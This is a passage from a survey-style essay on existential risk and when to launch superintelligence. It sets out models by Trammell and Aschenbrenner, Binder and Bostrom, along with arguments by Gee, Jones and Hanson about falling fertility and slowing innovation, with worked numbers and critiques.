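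Bostrom does not claim to know that the hypothesis is true. If it is, stopping AI would still leave humanity exposed to other inventions. *Extinction of the human species* also says new breakthroughs will probably make more devastating weapons possible. But the hypothesis allows for ways to avoid catastrophe, including much stronger preventive policing and global governance. These measures are also dangerous, because the surveillance needed to stop every home-made bomb could keep a tyranny in power.

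### The time of perils

Sagan, Parfit and Ord hoped that the danger would be temporary. On this view, humanity is in a "time of perils", when it can destroy itself but has not yet learned to protect itself, and the risk will peak and then fall. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use economics to explain why the risk might follow this path, and argue that faster growth could help humanity survive the dangerous period.

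They begin with a simple case in which the yearly risk depends only on the level of technology. Suppose humanity has to pass through a dangerous stage in which the risk is 0.2% a year. The chance of surviving this stage is 82% if it takes 100 years, and 90% if growth is twice as fast and it takes 50. If technology stops advancing during the dangerous stage, humanity stays there until a catastrophe happens. Returning to an earlier level of technology would not help much. The risk might be lower at first in a world reset to 1924, but that world would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

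This case gives no reason to expect that the dangerous stage will end. Trammell and Aschenbrenner therefore add a society that can give up some consumption for safety. It could consume an amount A, which grows with technology, but it consumes only a fraction x of it. The yearly risk is proportional to

A^α x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1.

Better technology raises the risk if x stays the same. But because β is greater than α, a society can always lower the risk by keeping consumption fixed and spending all additional output on safety.

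In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, a poor society accepts new dangers because it gains a lot from extra consumption. As it grows richer, it has more to lose and gains less from consuming more, so it spends a growing share of its resources on safety. The risk rises and then falls. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the theory that pollution follows the same path as countries get richer. Humanity has some chance of long-term survival only if the risk falls fast enough, which requires γ, a measure of how quickly the benefit of extra consumption declines, to be greater than 1.

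They illustrate the model with a γ of 1.5 and a present risk of about 0.1% a year, which starts to fall about 25 years from now. In this example, humanity has a 65% chance of surviving. If technology suddenly advanced by ten years, that chance would rise by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of these settings to make the illustration clear, so the results are not forecasts.

The argument works best for what Bostrom calls state risks, such as asteroids, which accumulate for as long as people remain in a dangerous situation. Step risks come from making a transition and, as *State vs step risk* explains, do not generally depend on how long it takes. If each new technology carries a fixed chance of disaster when people first try it, faster growth only brings the same dangers forward, and stopping growth is safest. Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that speed has an ambiguous effect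 on such risks, but in a later version of their paper (2025) they still find that the growth rate with the least total risk is typically positive.

2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business commentary on the later version, draws a stronger conclusion for executives: "Risk is not eliminated by waiting. It is outrun." But it also quotes Trammell and Aschenbrenner's warning that faster growth increases the risk from transitions if the danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experiments.

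They also assume that growth speeds up all technologies together. In one of their examples, speeding up dangerous technologies while safety tools arrive on a fixed schedule reduces the chance of survival to zero. Rushing to build superintelligence speeds up one technology, perhaps the most dangerous one. A comment quoted in *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* raises the concern that, if today's risk is low and AI will create a very high peak, faster growth brings humanity to that peak sooner. In the model, faster growth still lowers the total risk because humanity has to pass through the peak anyway. But this is a poor argument for faster growth if people could avoid the peak, or could lower it by spending more on safety without slowing growth.

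Trammell and Aschenbrenner also rely on good policy. One objection in the comments on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the 2019 post that introduced Aschenbrenner's first draft, was that states develop dangerous technology because of rivalry, not because their citizens consume too little. A richer state may feel just as threatened by its rivals as a poor one.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good reasons to expect the risk to fall. If it doesn't, reducing it today is worth surprisingly little. Suppose each century humanity survives is worth v and every century has the same risk r. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. Reducing this century's risk by a fraction f adds f × v, whatever r is. If the risk is 20% per century, for example, the future is worth 4v, and removing all of this century's risk raises that to 5v. The gain is small because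 later centuries remain as dangerous as before.

A summary of Thorstad's *High Risk, Low Reward* considers how the value of preventing a catastrophe changes if life gets better each century. At current estimates of the risk, the improvement adds only modestly to that value. The value becomes overwhelming if life improves quickly and humanity can also eliminate most of the risk.

Thorstad criticised an earlier draft of Aschenbrenner's model, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that the present one answers him. They have shown how a time of perils could end, but not that it will, and they note that other researchers consider current policy on existential risk far from optimal. Thorstad's calculation also applies to the argument that humanity needs superintelligence because it is doomed without it. That argument works only if superintelligence ends the danger almost permanently, because a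 superintelligence that protected humanity for a century and then left it as vulnerable as before would add only a century's worth of value.

### When to launch a superintelligence

Even if a superintelligence would end all other dangers, it might not be worth launching immediately, because waiting gives researchers time to make it safer. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Damon Binder, 2021) calculates the best time to launch.

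Let b be the background risk per year, and let X be the chance that launching now would end in catastrophe. Suppose that research reduces X at a rate of g per year. Launching at time t succeeds if humanity has survived until then and the launch goes well, so the probability of success is

e^(−bt) × (1 − X).

Waiting slightly longer costs b(1 − X), the chance of losing a future that a launch would have secured. It gains gX, the reduction in the danger from AI. Waiting is better as long as the gain exceeds the cost, and the two are equal when

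X = b / (b + g).

If the background risk is 0.1% a year and AI risk falls by 5% a year, the threshold for launching is an AI risk of about 2%. AI risk that starts at 20% takes about 46 years to fall to that level. Humanity has a 95% chance of surviving the wait and then a 98% chance of a successful launch, which gives a 94% chance overall. Launching immediately gives an 80% chance.

| Background risk per year (b) | Yearly fall in AI risk (g) | Launch when AI risk reaches | Wait, starting from 20% | Chance of success |
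|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5% | 0.2% | 92 years | 99% |
| 0.1% | 5% | 2% | 46 years | 94% |
| 1% | 5% | 17% | 4 years | 80% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 79 years | 84% |

In all four cases, waiting is still better, even though humanity would certainly go extinct eventually without superintelligence. If AI risk falls at 5% a year, launching immediately is best only if the background risk is at least 1.25% a year, or about 71% over a century. The estimates from Ord, the tournament and Metaculus are all far lower, and imply waits of roughly 50 to 100 years.

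The formula assumes that people who try to build superintelligence will manage to, and that a successful one removes the background risk entirely. It treats all successes as equally good and leaves out both what happens before the launch and futures worse than extinction. It also assumes that whoever is waiting can stop everyone else from launching, so a 46-year wait is not possible if a less careful group would launch next year.

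The right value of b depends on who is deciding. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He treats individual mortality as the background risk, which makes b much larger and the wait much shorter. A government that fears nuclear attack might also use a higher b than is right for humanity as a whole. Binder points out that a new safety technique could then lower X just enough for such a government to launch, when humanity would have done better to wait for X to fall further.

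The least certain number is g. If nobody does safety research during the wait, g is zero, and waiting only exposes people to the background risk for longer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the economist Li Gan notes that nobody has measured how much a given amount of safety research reduces the danger. His scenario relies on the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In it, an AI company that devoted all its computing power to safety research would halve the danger in 2.9 months. If AI risk fell by 5% a year, as in the example above, halving it would take 14 years.

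Gan also counts the danger of keeping a powerful model in use, which continues during a pause in development. Binder's formula omits this danger because all of its AI risk arises at launch. A long wait therefore looks better before anyone has built a dangerous system than afterwards.

### How superintelligence would affect the other risks

Many people expect superintelligence to protect humanity. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, found five speakers who argued that it would solve existential threats such as nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and climate change. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a more general version of this argument as an objection to its own case for early preparation. The objection is that a misaligned superintelligence will take over and the other problems will no longer matter, while an aligned one can solve them,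 so people should work on alignment now and leave the rest until later.

But the other dangers may get worse before an aligned superintelligence exists. AI has already sped up biology. When Ord wrote *The Precipice*, biologists had determined the structures of about 50,000 proteins, and the AI system AlphaFold has since predicted some 200 million. Ord warned in 2024 that language models could also help people with little training to engineer and release a pandemic pathogen. Very few people want to do so, but as more people gain the means, it becomes more likely that one of those few will have them. Superintelligence could also raise the risk of war, because a state might attack a rival to stop it from using superintelligence to gain a decisive advantage.

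The possible benefit of superintelligence also varies by danger. Deflecting asteroids would do little for human survival, because natural risks are already so small. Most of the 9% in Ord's table comes from engineered pandemics and from unforeseen and other human-made risks. A superintelligence might detect a new disease early and design a vaccine quickly, but it might also invent the dangerous technologies that the row for unforeseen risks was meant to cover.

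People can reduce some of these risks without advanced AI. Ord describes genetic sequencing that could detect an unknown virus in waste water before anyone notices symptoms, and air filters and ultraviolet light that would slow its spread. *How do AI timelines affect existential risk* recommends working on AI safety and developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. Such measures would also make it safer to delay superintelligence. In Binder's model, halving the background risk from 0.1% to 0.05% a year lengthens the best delay from 46 to 60 years and raises the chance of success from 94% to 96%.

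## Falling birth rates and slow decline

Most estimates of the background risk concern sudden catastrophes, but humanity could also die out gradually if every generation had too few children to replace itself. Henry Gee, a palaeontologist and senior editor at *Nature*, thinks the population is about to start shrinking and that the decline will end in extinction. He made his case in a 2021 *Scientific American* article, *Humans Are Doomed to Go Extinct*, and then at greater length in a book, *The Decline and Fall of the Human Empire*.

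### Gee's case

Gee begins with humanity's low genetic variation. Humans were rare for most of their roughly 315,000-year history and came close to extinction, perhaps more than once. Everyone alive descends from a small number of survivors, so a few troops of wild chimpanzees contain more genetic variation than all of humanity. A species with little variation is less likely to include individuals who can withstand a new disease or a change in climate.

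Some of the causes he gives for falling birth rates are welcome, such as contraception and the emancipation of women. Others are economic, since people who struggle to match their parents' standard of living may put off having children. He also mentions an unexplained fall in sperm quality, which he suggests may be due to pollution or the stress of city life.

Gee considers "extinction debt" the most insidious threat. A species can lose so much habitat that its extinction becomes unavoidable long before its last member dies. According to Gee, the species most at risk are those that dominate their habitat, and humans dominate the whole planet, taking 25% to 40% of the organic matter that plants produce. Humanity might therefore already be "a dead species walking".

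In an interview with the New Zealand broadcaster RNZ, *Why Homo sapiens are doomed to go extinct* (2021), Gee expected extinction "within a few 100 to 1,000 years, maybe". In his book, Gee (2025) allows up to 10,000 years and thinks humans can avoid extinction only by founding successful colonies in space within the next two centuries.

The genetic argument is weak for a population of billions. *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, a study of why the Neanderthals died out, simulated populations that started with 50 to 5,000 members. When inbreeding did as much harm as it does in modern humans, only the populations that started with 50 risked extinction. The simulation doesn't cover a new disease that everyone might be vulnerable to. But humanity already had little genetic variation when its population was small, and it has since grown to more than eight billion.

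Gee also exaggerates the fall in births when he writes that in most countries the birth rate is "now well below the death rate". More than half of all countries have too few births to replace the current generation in the long run. But a country with many young adults can have low fertility and still have more births than deaths. According to UN figures reproduced in Scoop's *UN Projects World Population To Peak Within This Century*, the population has peaked in 63 countries and areas and will probably keep growing until at least 2054 in 126 others.

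Extinction debt seems to describe a different kind of decline. Animals that have lost their habitat run short of food or places to breed, whereas people are living longer. Gee himself says that people are more comfortable than in 1968. He also says mammal species tend to last a million years or so, which would give humanity nearly 700,000 more years. His argument for a much earlier end therefore depends mainly on birth rates.

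### Birth rates now

Demographers measure fertility by the number of children an average woman would have over her lifetime at current birth rates. In countries with low mortality, a population needs about 2.1 children per woman to replace itself. The figure is slightly above two because more boys than girls are born and some children die before they can become parents.

The world average has fallen from four children per woman in the mid-1970s to about 2.2, according to the German demographer Frank Swiaczny in dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* (2026). The population is still growing because the large generations born earlier are now having children and because people live longer. In its central projection, the UN's *World Population Prospects 2024* has the population peaking at 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and falling to 10.2 billion by 2100. It gives an 80% chance that the peak will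 come this century, up from the UN's estimate of about 30% a decade earlier.

In *Terra Incognita* (2026), the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick expect the world's population to peak even sooner, at about nine billion around 2056. They estimate that world fertility is now probably below replacement, which had never happened before, even in wars or pandemics. They found a long-term decline in 219 of the 236 countries and territories they studied, with no sign of it stopping in any of the 219. To their surprise, the recent fall has been greatest in poor and middle-income countries, and among poorer and less educated women. The Russian news site PLN Pskov reports in *Рождаемость в мире впервые опустилась ниже уровня воспроизводства населения* that Thailand's rate is 0.87 and Colombia's 1.01, and that Mexico's rate of 1.51 is lower than that of non-Hispanic white women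 in the United States.

China's population is already 9.6 million below the UN's 2024 projection, according to Wood Mackenzie's *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026). But even in the UN's scenario for low birth rates, world population peaks at 8.9 billion in 2053 and falls to seven billion in 2100, about the same as in 2011. Predicting extinction from these projections requires assuming that fertility will stay low for many centuries after they end.

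### The arithmetic of constant decline

If women have 1.4 children on average and replacement is 2.1, each generation is two thirds the size of the one before. Ten billion people become 6.7 billion after one generation and 4.4 billion after two. After 23 generations, or about 700 years, fewer than a million are left.

The table starts from ten billion people and assumes 30 years per generation. It includes the time until fewer than 5,000 people remain, the threshold for human extinction in the 2022 forecasting tournament. *Living on the edge*, another study of the Neanderthals, also treats 5,000 as the point of no return.

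| Children per woman | Size of each generation relative to the last | Years until below 1 million | Years until below 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 86% | 1,800 | 2,850 |
| 1.4 | 67% | 690 | 1,080 |
| 1.0 | 48% | 390 | 600 |

Fertility does not have to be very low for this to happen. At a constant 1.96 children per woman, ten billion people would dwindle to one in 10,000 years, Gee's later deadline. But fertility would have to stay at that level for more than 300 generations. Extrapolating over such long periods can give absurd results in either direction. In 1968, when the biologist Paul Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb*, the world's population was growing by about 2% a year. Another 700 years of growth at that rate would have produced more than three quadrillion people.

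In *After the Spike*, the economists Spears and Geruso (2025) nonetheless argue that the most likely future is long-term decline, with people worldwide choosing to have too few children to replace themselves. They also argue that a stable population would be better than a shrinking one, and that nobody yet knows how to stabilise it, although humanity could learn. Bob Morris quotes these three main claims in a review of the book. In a critical reply, *Defusing the Depopulation Bomb*, Karpf stresses how much depends on how long birth rates stay low. The future will be far emptier than the present if the birth rate stays below two "in perpetuity". Spears and Geruso's case for acting does not require them to show that this will happen, because it doesn't depend on extinction. If the population fell to one billion and stayed there, far fewer people would live than if it held at eight billion,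 which is a great loss on an impersonal view.

Slow decline also affects the choice about superintelligence differently from a constant yearly risk. At 1.4 children per woman, the chance that humanity dies out from low birth rates is practically zero for several centuries and then rises towards certainty, so it adds almost nothing to the background risk over the next hundred years. Slow decline could still make a human future without superintelligence less valuable if fewer people live in it or their lives are worse.

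### Chance in small populations

In *Threshold fertility for the avoidance of extinction under critical conditions*, Cuaresma, Ito and colleagues (2025) put the fertility needed to avoid extinction at 2.7 children per woman, well above the usual replacement level of 2.1. Their model follows the descendants of a single woman. Each woman has a random number of children (a Poisson distribution around the average), each child is equally likely to be a boy or a girl, and nobody dies before adulthood. The line ends when a generation contains no males or no females.

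Most such lines die out quickly through bad luck. When women average two children, 14% have none. Two siblings are the same sex half the time, which ends the line if they are its only members. In 100 simulated lines with an average of 2.1 children, 94 died out within 20 generations without reaching ten people. The other six kept growing.

The six survivors show why the threshold doesn't apply to humanity as a whole. In a model without early deaths, an average of 2.1 children makes a large population grow by 5% a generation, so a line that gets through its first few generations is fairly safe. The figure of 2.7 fits a much harsher condition, in which a woman's daughters can have children only if she also has a son, although real people find partners outside their families. At 2.7 children per woman, she would have 1.35 daughters on average and a 74% chance of at least one son, which multiply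 to about one daughter able to continue the line.

Chance also matters less as numbers rise. Under the same random process, ten women with an average of two children each will have about 20 children, but the total typically varies by four or five, which is more than 20%. For a million women, the typical variation is less than 0.1%. Cuaresma and colleagues accept that humanity is unlikely to face immediate extinction, and apply their result to endangered species, isolated communities and individual family lines. At current fertility in rich countries, they expect almost every family line to end eventually. The population can still survive, because the remaining lines replace those that end.

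Chance could therefore wipe out a humanity that had already shrunk to a few thousand people, but at 1.4 children per woman the population would take about a thousand years to fall that far. A space colony, Gee's proposed escape, would probably start small, which is when chance and inbreeding are most dangerous, and it would also shrink if the settlers kept the birth rates of the countries they had left.

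### Fewer people and fewer ideas

A shrinking humanity might also stop getting richer. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, starts from a common assumption in economics, that living standards rise because people discover new ideas, which everyone can then use. In his simplest model, the growth rate of knowledge is proportional to the number of people. A constant population then produces steady growth for ever. If the population shrinks at a constant rate η, growth slows at the same rate, and income per person approaches a ceiling of

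y₀ × e^(g/η),

where y₀ is today's income and g is today's growth rate. With growth of 1% a year and a population falling by 1% a year, the ceiling is about 2.7 times today's income. That is what another century of growth at today's rate would bring, spread over a much longer period.

The ceiling on income is lower if new ideas get harder to find as knowledge accumulates. Using estimates of how quickly this happens, Jones puts the ceiling at only 60–90% above today's income. He calls the outcome an "Empty Planet", in which living standards stagnate while the population gradually vanishes. They stagnate because the population keeps shrinking. A small but stable population would keep adding ideas, and its income would rise without limit, though more and more slowly.

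Jones also asks what would happen if society adopted the best possible policy on births. In his model, people have fewer children than would be best because they don't take into account that their children's ideas will benefit everyone. If society corrects this early, population and income can both grow indefinitely, but if it waits until productivity growth has fallen to about 0.1% a year, even the best policy leads to an empty planet, because there is already so much knowledge per person that more ideas add little. People could still have more children at that point, but in the model this would no longer be the best policy.

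None of this shows that humanity will die out. Jones assumes low fertility in part of the paper and derives it from people's preferences elsewhere, but he gives no mechanism by which stagnation itself would kill anyone. People would end up richer than they are today. If knowledge decayed, however, living standards would fall. Jones mentions evidence that knowledge has decayed in small, isolated societies. Technology in Tasmania declined over thousands of years, and the people of nearby Flinders Island died out several thousand years after settling there. But the economist who drew attention to those cases thought they were of limited importance for the world as a whole.

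AI could remove the ceiling on knowledge. If machines did the work of M researchers, the growth of knowledge in the simplest model would depend on the number of people plus M, and it would not have to slow down as long as M grew enough to offset the fall in population. Jones names this as one way his model could fail to predict the future. The AI would have to be good enough to do a large share of research, but it would not have to be superintelligent. It would not raise the birth rate by itself, so incomes could grow forever while the population still died out. Jones also suggests two ways the population itself might stop shrinking. Medicine might reduce mortality to zero, or groups with high fertility might come to make up most of the population. He stresses that his results are not a forecast.

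### Hanson's innovation pause

The economist Robin Hanson does make a forecast. In *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he assumes that innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy, and that the economy will grow for about 30 more years and then shrink with the population. If it has been doubling every D years and starts to halve every H years, all the output of the endless decline adds up to what continued growth would have produced in

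D × log₂(1 + H/D) years.

The economy has recently doubled about every 24 years. With a fertility rate of 1.48, the population halves every 60 years, and the formula gives 43 years' worth of innovation at the familiar pace. The 30 years of growth bring the expected total to about 73 years' worth. Other fertility rates give totals between 58 and 92. Hanson expects innovation to then pause for several centuries.

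Hanson and Jones both think discovery depends closely on the number of people. One reader of Hanson's post replied that the causation has mostly run the other way, with innovation making population growth possible, and that better institutions could produce more innovation from a much smaller population. Hanson thinks governments and firms have long tried to promote innovation without much success.

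Hanson does not expect extinction. In *The Insular Fertile Future*, he calculates that a population of seven billion that halved every two generations would take about 1,600 years to die out. He thinks selection would more likely raise fertility first, through the growth of insular religious communities such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, he compares these communities to the Christians who came to dominate a declining Roman Empire. He worries that such communities may discard much that people now value.

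### Whether low fertility can last for centuries

If people tend to have about as many children as their parents did, through either genes or upbringing, selection works against any long decline. Suppose 99% of ten billion people have 1.4 children per woman, the other 1% have three, and children always have the same fertility as their parents. The total falls to about 1.7 billion after six generations, when the two groups are about equal in size. It then rises, passing ten billion again after about 13 generations, or 390 years. Humanity would dwindle away only if fertility stayed below replacement in every group large enough to survive, not just on average.

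High-fertility minorities may not keep growing, because children do not always follow their parents. If more than 30% of the children in the larger families adopted the habits of the majority, the minority would shrink too. Hanson notes that many young people leave high-fertility communities, and doubts that these groups can grow for long unless they isolate themselves further. *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth* reports that the Amish grew from about 5,000 in 1920 to 280,000 in 2013, even though a substantial share of their children leave. With more than six children per family, they could lose almost two thirds of each generation and still replace themselves. Their population has doubled about every 16 years. Even if its growth slowed to 1% a year, there would be about 300 million Amish after seven centuries, by which time everyone else would have fallen below a million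 at 1.4 children per woman.

Jabberwocking's *I don't think the Amish are the future of America* attributes the high fertility of groups like the Amish to their practice of keeping women at home and poorly educated. If so, these groups may find it hard to keep growing as their daughters gain other choices. But lack of schooling can't be the whole explanation, since Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick find that less educated women elsewhere are now having far fewer children as well. The argument also requires only that some group, not necessarily the Amish and perhaps one that does not exist yet, has enough children and keeps enough of them as members.

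In *Bow To Our Future Overlords*, Hanson writes that societies that worried about falling fertility and tried to reverse it have consistently failed, and that the decline has continued for about 250 years with only temporary interruptions. He thinks that large enough payments to parents would work, and that governments could finance them with debt because the children would later pay taxes. But he doubts that elites would accept the effects on things they value, such as gender equality and long schooling. His argument is a good reason to expect the population to fall this century and perhaps the next, but a much weaker reason to expect every policy to fail for another 20 or 30 generations. By then, a society that had lost nine tenths of its people might be willing to pay far more for children than any government pays now.

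Some remedies, such as longer lives, artificial wombs and cheap robot carers, require research, and Hanson warns that people have less than a century to invent them and make them affordable before innovation stalls. He says the same of human-level AI, and argues that slowing AI down makes the deadline harder to meet. By his own figures, though, a ten-year pause would use up only part of that time. Missing the deadline would mean centuries of stagnation in a shrinking world, which might leave people more exposed to a sudden catastrophe. But selection for larger families needs no new technology and would continue throughout.

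## Bostrom's argument that everyone alive dies without superintelligence

Humanity could recover from centuries of low birth rates, but everyone alive today would be dead by then. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers only people who already exist. The main danger they face without superintelligence is ordinary death. He compares their situation to that of a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have bypass surgery, which he thinks is a better analogy than the Russian roulette that critics of AI development often invoke. Without the operation, the patient's small daily risk of death adds up until they die. The operation may kill the patient immediately, but if it succeeds, they gain many more years in better health.

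Bostrom had made part of this argument before. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading guide to his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, a person-affecting view favours speed because advanced technology might save people who would otherwise die this century. But in 2003 he showed that on an impersonal view even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it makes extinction less likely.

### The 97% threshold

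Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. (World life expectancy at birth is about 73, and the median age is a little over 30.) If superintelligence succeeds, he assumes that medicine will keep everyone's risk of dying as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate, people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability x, it raises life expectancy when

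(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1%.

The general formula also allows life to get better or worse. Let m₀ be the yearly risk of death without superintelligence and m₁ the risk after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of life in each case. At a constant yearly risk m, the average remaining lifespan is 1/m, so launching is better when (1 − x)q₁/m₁ is greater than q₀/m₀. As Bostrom writes it, the condition is

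x < 1 − q₀m₁/(q₁m₀).

If life after the launch is twice as good, the threshold rises from 97.1% to 98.6%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives, and their quality stays the same, the threshold falls to 33%.

The threshold is so high because 1,400 years is 35 times as long as 40. Bostrom calls the 1,400-year figure conservative, since superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infectious diseases. But the calculation assumes everyone would get the longer life. One reader of the paper suggested that perhaps only billionaires would benefit. If one person in a hundred lived for another 1,400 years and everyone else for another 40, the average would be 53.6 years and the threshold would be 25%.

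The calculation also assumes that a failed launch kills people quickly, but another reader feared that a powerful few would control the AI and keep everyone else in servitude. If failure meant 1,400 years of life as bad as ordinary life is good, the threshold would be 49%.

Bostrom denies that the simple model shows that a 97% risk is acceptable. In a footnote, he says that x can also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. A reader pointed out that killing 97% of people for certain would then be acceptable under the model if it let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the model shows only under what conditions life expectancy rises. It does not account for how the years are distributed or whether people value their thousandth year as much as their fortieth. He added that killing a random part of the population may be morally different from allowing technology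 to advance, even if the expected outcomes are the same.

### How long to wait

A patient might put off surgery until a better surgeon is available, and humanity might put off superintelligence until it is safer. Bostrom's next models assume that research reduces the risk from AI by a fixed percentage each year, while people keep dying at a rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5%, a year. Waiting costs those who die in the meantime their chance of a much longer life. It gives the survivors a safer launch and a little more ordinary life. The costs and benefits are equal when the risk from AI has fallen to

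(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s + ρ).

Here s is the speed of safety progress, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future, which is zero in the first version. If the risk falls by 10% a year, s is about 0.105 and launching becomes the best choice once the risk reaches 18.6%. A risk that starts at 20% falls to that level in eight months, and one that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years.

Long waits are pointless if safety improves either very slowly or very quickly. With a starting risk of 50%, it is best to launch immediately if the risk falls by only 1% a year, because too many people would die before the launch became much safer. If the risk instead falls by 50% a year, waiting 3.9 years is enough.

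Bostrom then adds three complications. Discounting means people care less about a year of life the further away it is. Better quality means life after a successful launch is worth more per year, in this case twice as much. Risk aversion means each extra year matters less to someone who already expects many. For example, few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately.

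| Assumptions | Wait from 20% risk, falling 10% a year | Wait from 50% risk, falling 10% a year | 50% risk, no progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discounting | 8 months | 9.4 years | Launch at once |
| Low discount rate (1.5%) | 1.7 years | 10.4 years | Launch at once |
| Medium discount rate (3%) | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | Never launch |
| Medium rate, life twice as good | None | 6.7 years | Launch at once |
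| The same, with risk aversion | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | Launch at once |

The last column changes from "launch at once" to "never" because discounting removes most of the value of a very long life. At 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years are worth about 33 years of life today, and an expected 40 years are worth about 18. The longer life is then worth less than twice as much as the shorter one, so the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%. At the low rate of 1.5%, the limit is 61%, so a 50% risk is still acceptable.

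Making life twice as good raises the limit to 72%, and launching at once is again the best choice in some cases. But better quality can shorten the wait only so far. If the risk falls by 10% a year and people discount at 3%, launching immediately is never best at a risk above 34%, however good life would be afterwards. When the gain in quality is very large, people's main concern is to survive until the better life begins, and a short wait improves their chances. If the gain is large enough, discounting becomes a reason to hurry, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

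Bostrom takes his measure of risk aversion, 0.26, from research in health economics. This is fairly mild: someone this risk-averse would refuse a coin toss between death and double their lifespan, but would accept if winning gave them about 2.6 times their lifespan. Under the assumptions in the table's last row, a risk of killing everyone that starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year is still 20.6% at the best time to launch.

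### A pause once capable systems exist

These models assume that safety improves at a steady rate and that a superintelligence is ready to launch at any time, but researchers can now study only its predecessors. Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once they have the system itself, because they can test it directly and use it to help. Progress should then slow as they run out of easier problems.

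Bostrom sets out a schedule in which risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after a capable system exists, by 25% over the next year, by 5% or 10% a year for the following five years, and by 2% a year after that. If such a system existed today and the initial risk was 20%, the best pause would be 1.3 years, which would bring the risk down to about 10%. The best pause would be 0.3 years if the initial risk was 5%, and 6.3 years if it was 80%.

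The most common pauses in these results follow from the schedule, because it is often best to launch just as a stage ends and progress slows. The first stage ends after 3.6 months, the second after 1.3 years and the third after 6.3 years. Bostrom gives no measurements to support the rates and advises readers not to fixate on the exact numbers. The more robust result is that a pause is most useful when safety research is fastest.

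The same reasoning can favour reaching that point sooner. Suppose a capable system is ten years away, the risk is 20%, and research reduces it by 5% a year until then. Ten years of research would lower the risk to 12%, but a 1.3-year pause with the real system would lower it to about 10%. If people could choose the timing, they would do best to build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and launch it 8.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

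Letting test results decide when to launch would be better still. In another version of the model, nobody knows how dangerous the system is, but it is tested each time safety work has reduced the risk by another 20%. The chance of failing a test equals the risk at the time. Good results lead to an earlier launch and bad ones to a later one. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it brings the launch forward by two years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. People gain from testing in both cases, but only if whoever controls the system is willing to act on a bad result.

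Slowing down at the end also requires someone able to pause. Bostrom prefers that the leading developer use up its lead on safety work, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates current leads at a few months, which is shorter than many of the pauses he recommends. A government or international ban could last longer, but he warns that it could also drive development underground or into the military, let computing power accumulate for a sudden jump, or become permanent. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

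### Why individuals and the species get different answers

For humanity as a whole, the risk of waiting is extinction, since new people replace those who die, but each person faces the much higher risk of dying. Binder's rule sets the launch threshold at b/(b + g). With safety progress (g) of 5% a year and an extinction risk (b) of 0.1%, the threshold is 2%, which means waiting 46 years if the risk starts at 20%. With b at 2.5%, the threshold is 33%, so the same 20% risk would justify an immediate launch to extend individual lives. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* draws the worrying conclusion that selfish people should take bigger gambles than are good for humanity.

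But a death rate of 2.5% a year is too high for the next few years. That constant rate gives an average of 40 more years of life, but real deaths are concentrated in old age. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75% of the world's population. The lower rate doesn't change the 97% threshold, which depends only on total life expectancy, but it does mean that far fewer people would die during a short delay.

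| Yearly background risk | What it measures | Launch when AI risk reaches | Wait, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | Extinction | 2% | 46 years |
| 0.75% | Death, at the current world rate | 13% | 9 years |
| 2.5% | Death, at Bostrom's constant rate | 33% | None |

Using the current death rate has a similar effect in Bostrom's own model. With no discounting and a risk that falls by 10% a year from 20%, the best delay before launch rises from eight months to about 11 years. It would be slightly shorter in practice, because the death rate rises as people now alive get older. The change is smaller if life after the launch is better. With life twice as good and a 3% discount rate, the best delay rises from zero to about two and a half years.

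Medical progress could further reduce the harm of waiting. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that ageing will slow by 90% within five years, even without superintelligence. Waiting 50 years would then be no worse for them than waiting less than ten years is now. In his main schedule, with a starting risk of 50%, reducing the death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years. One reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is, although he models the progress of AI safety in great detail.

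Others asked why he had left out cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope that future technology will revive them. Bostrom replied that cryonics and longevity medicine would both be good ways to make longer waits worthwhile. He thinks there is a decent chance that cryonic preservation already works, but very few people sign up for it. People would accept longevity medicine more readily, though progress so far has been slow. He thinks that if people could become safe both individually and collectively, even the person-affecting view would favour developing AI much more slowly.

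### Jones on growth and extinction

Economic growth gives people another reason to accept risk from AI. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks when to continue rapid AI progress and when to stop it. In his model, AI speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction while it runs, and a planner chooses when to turn it off.

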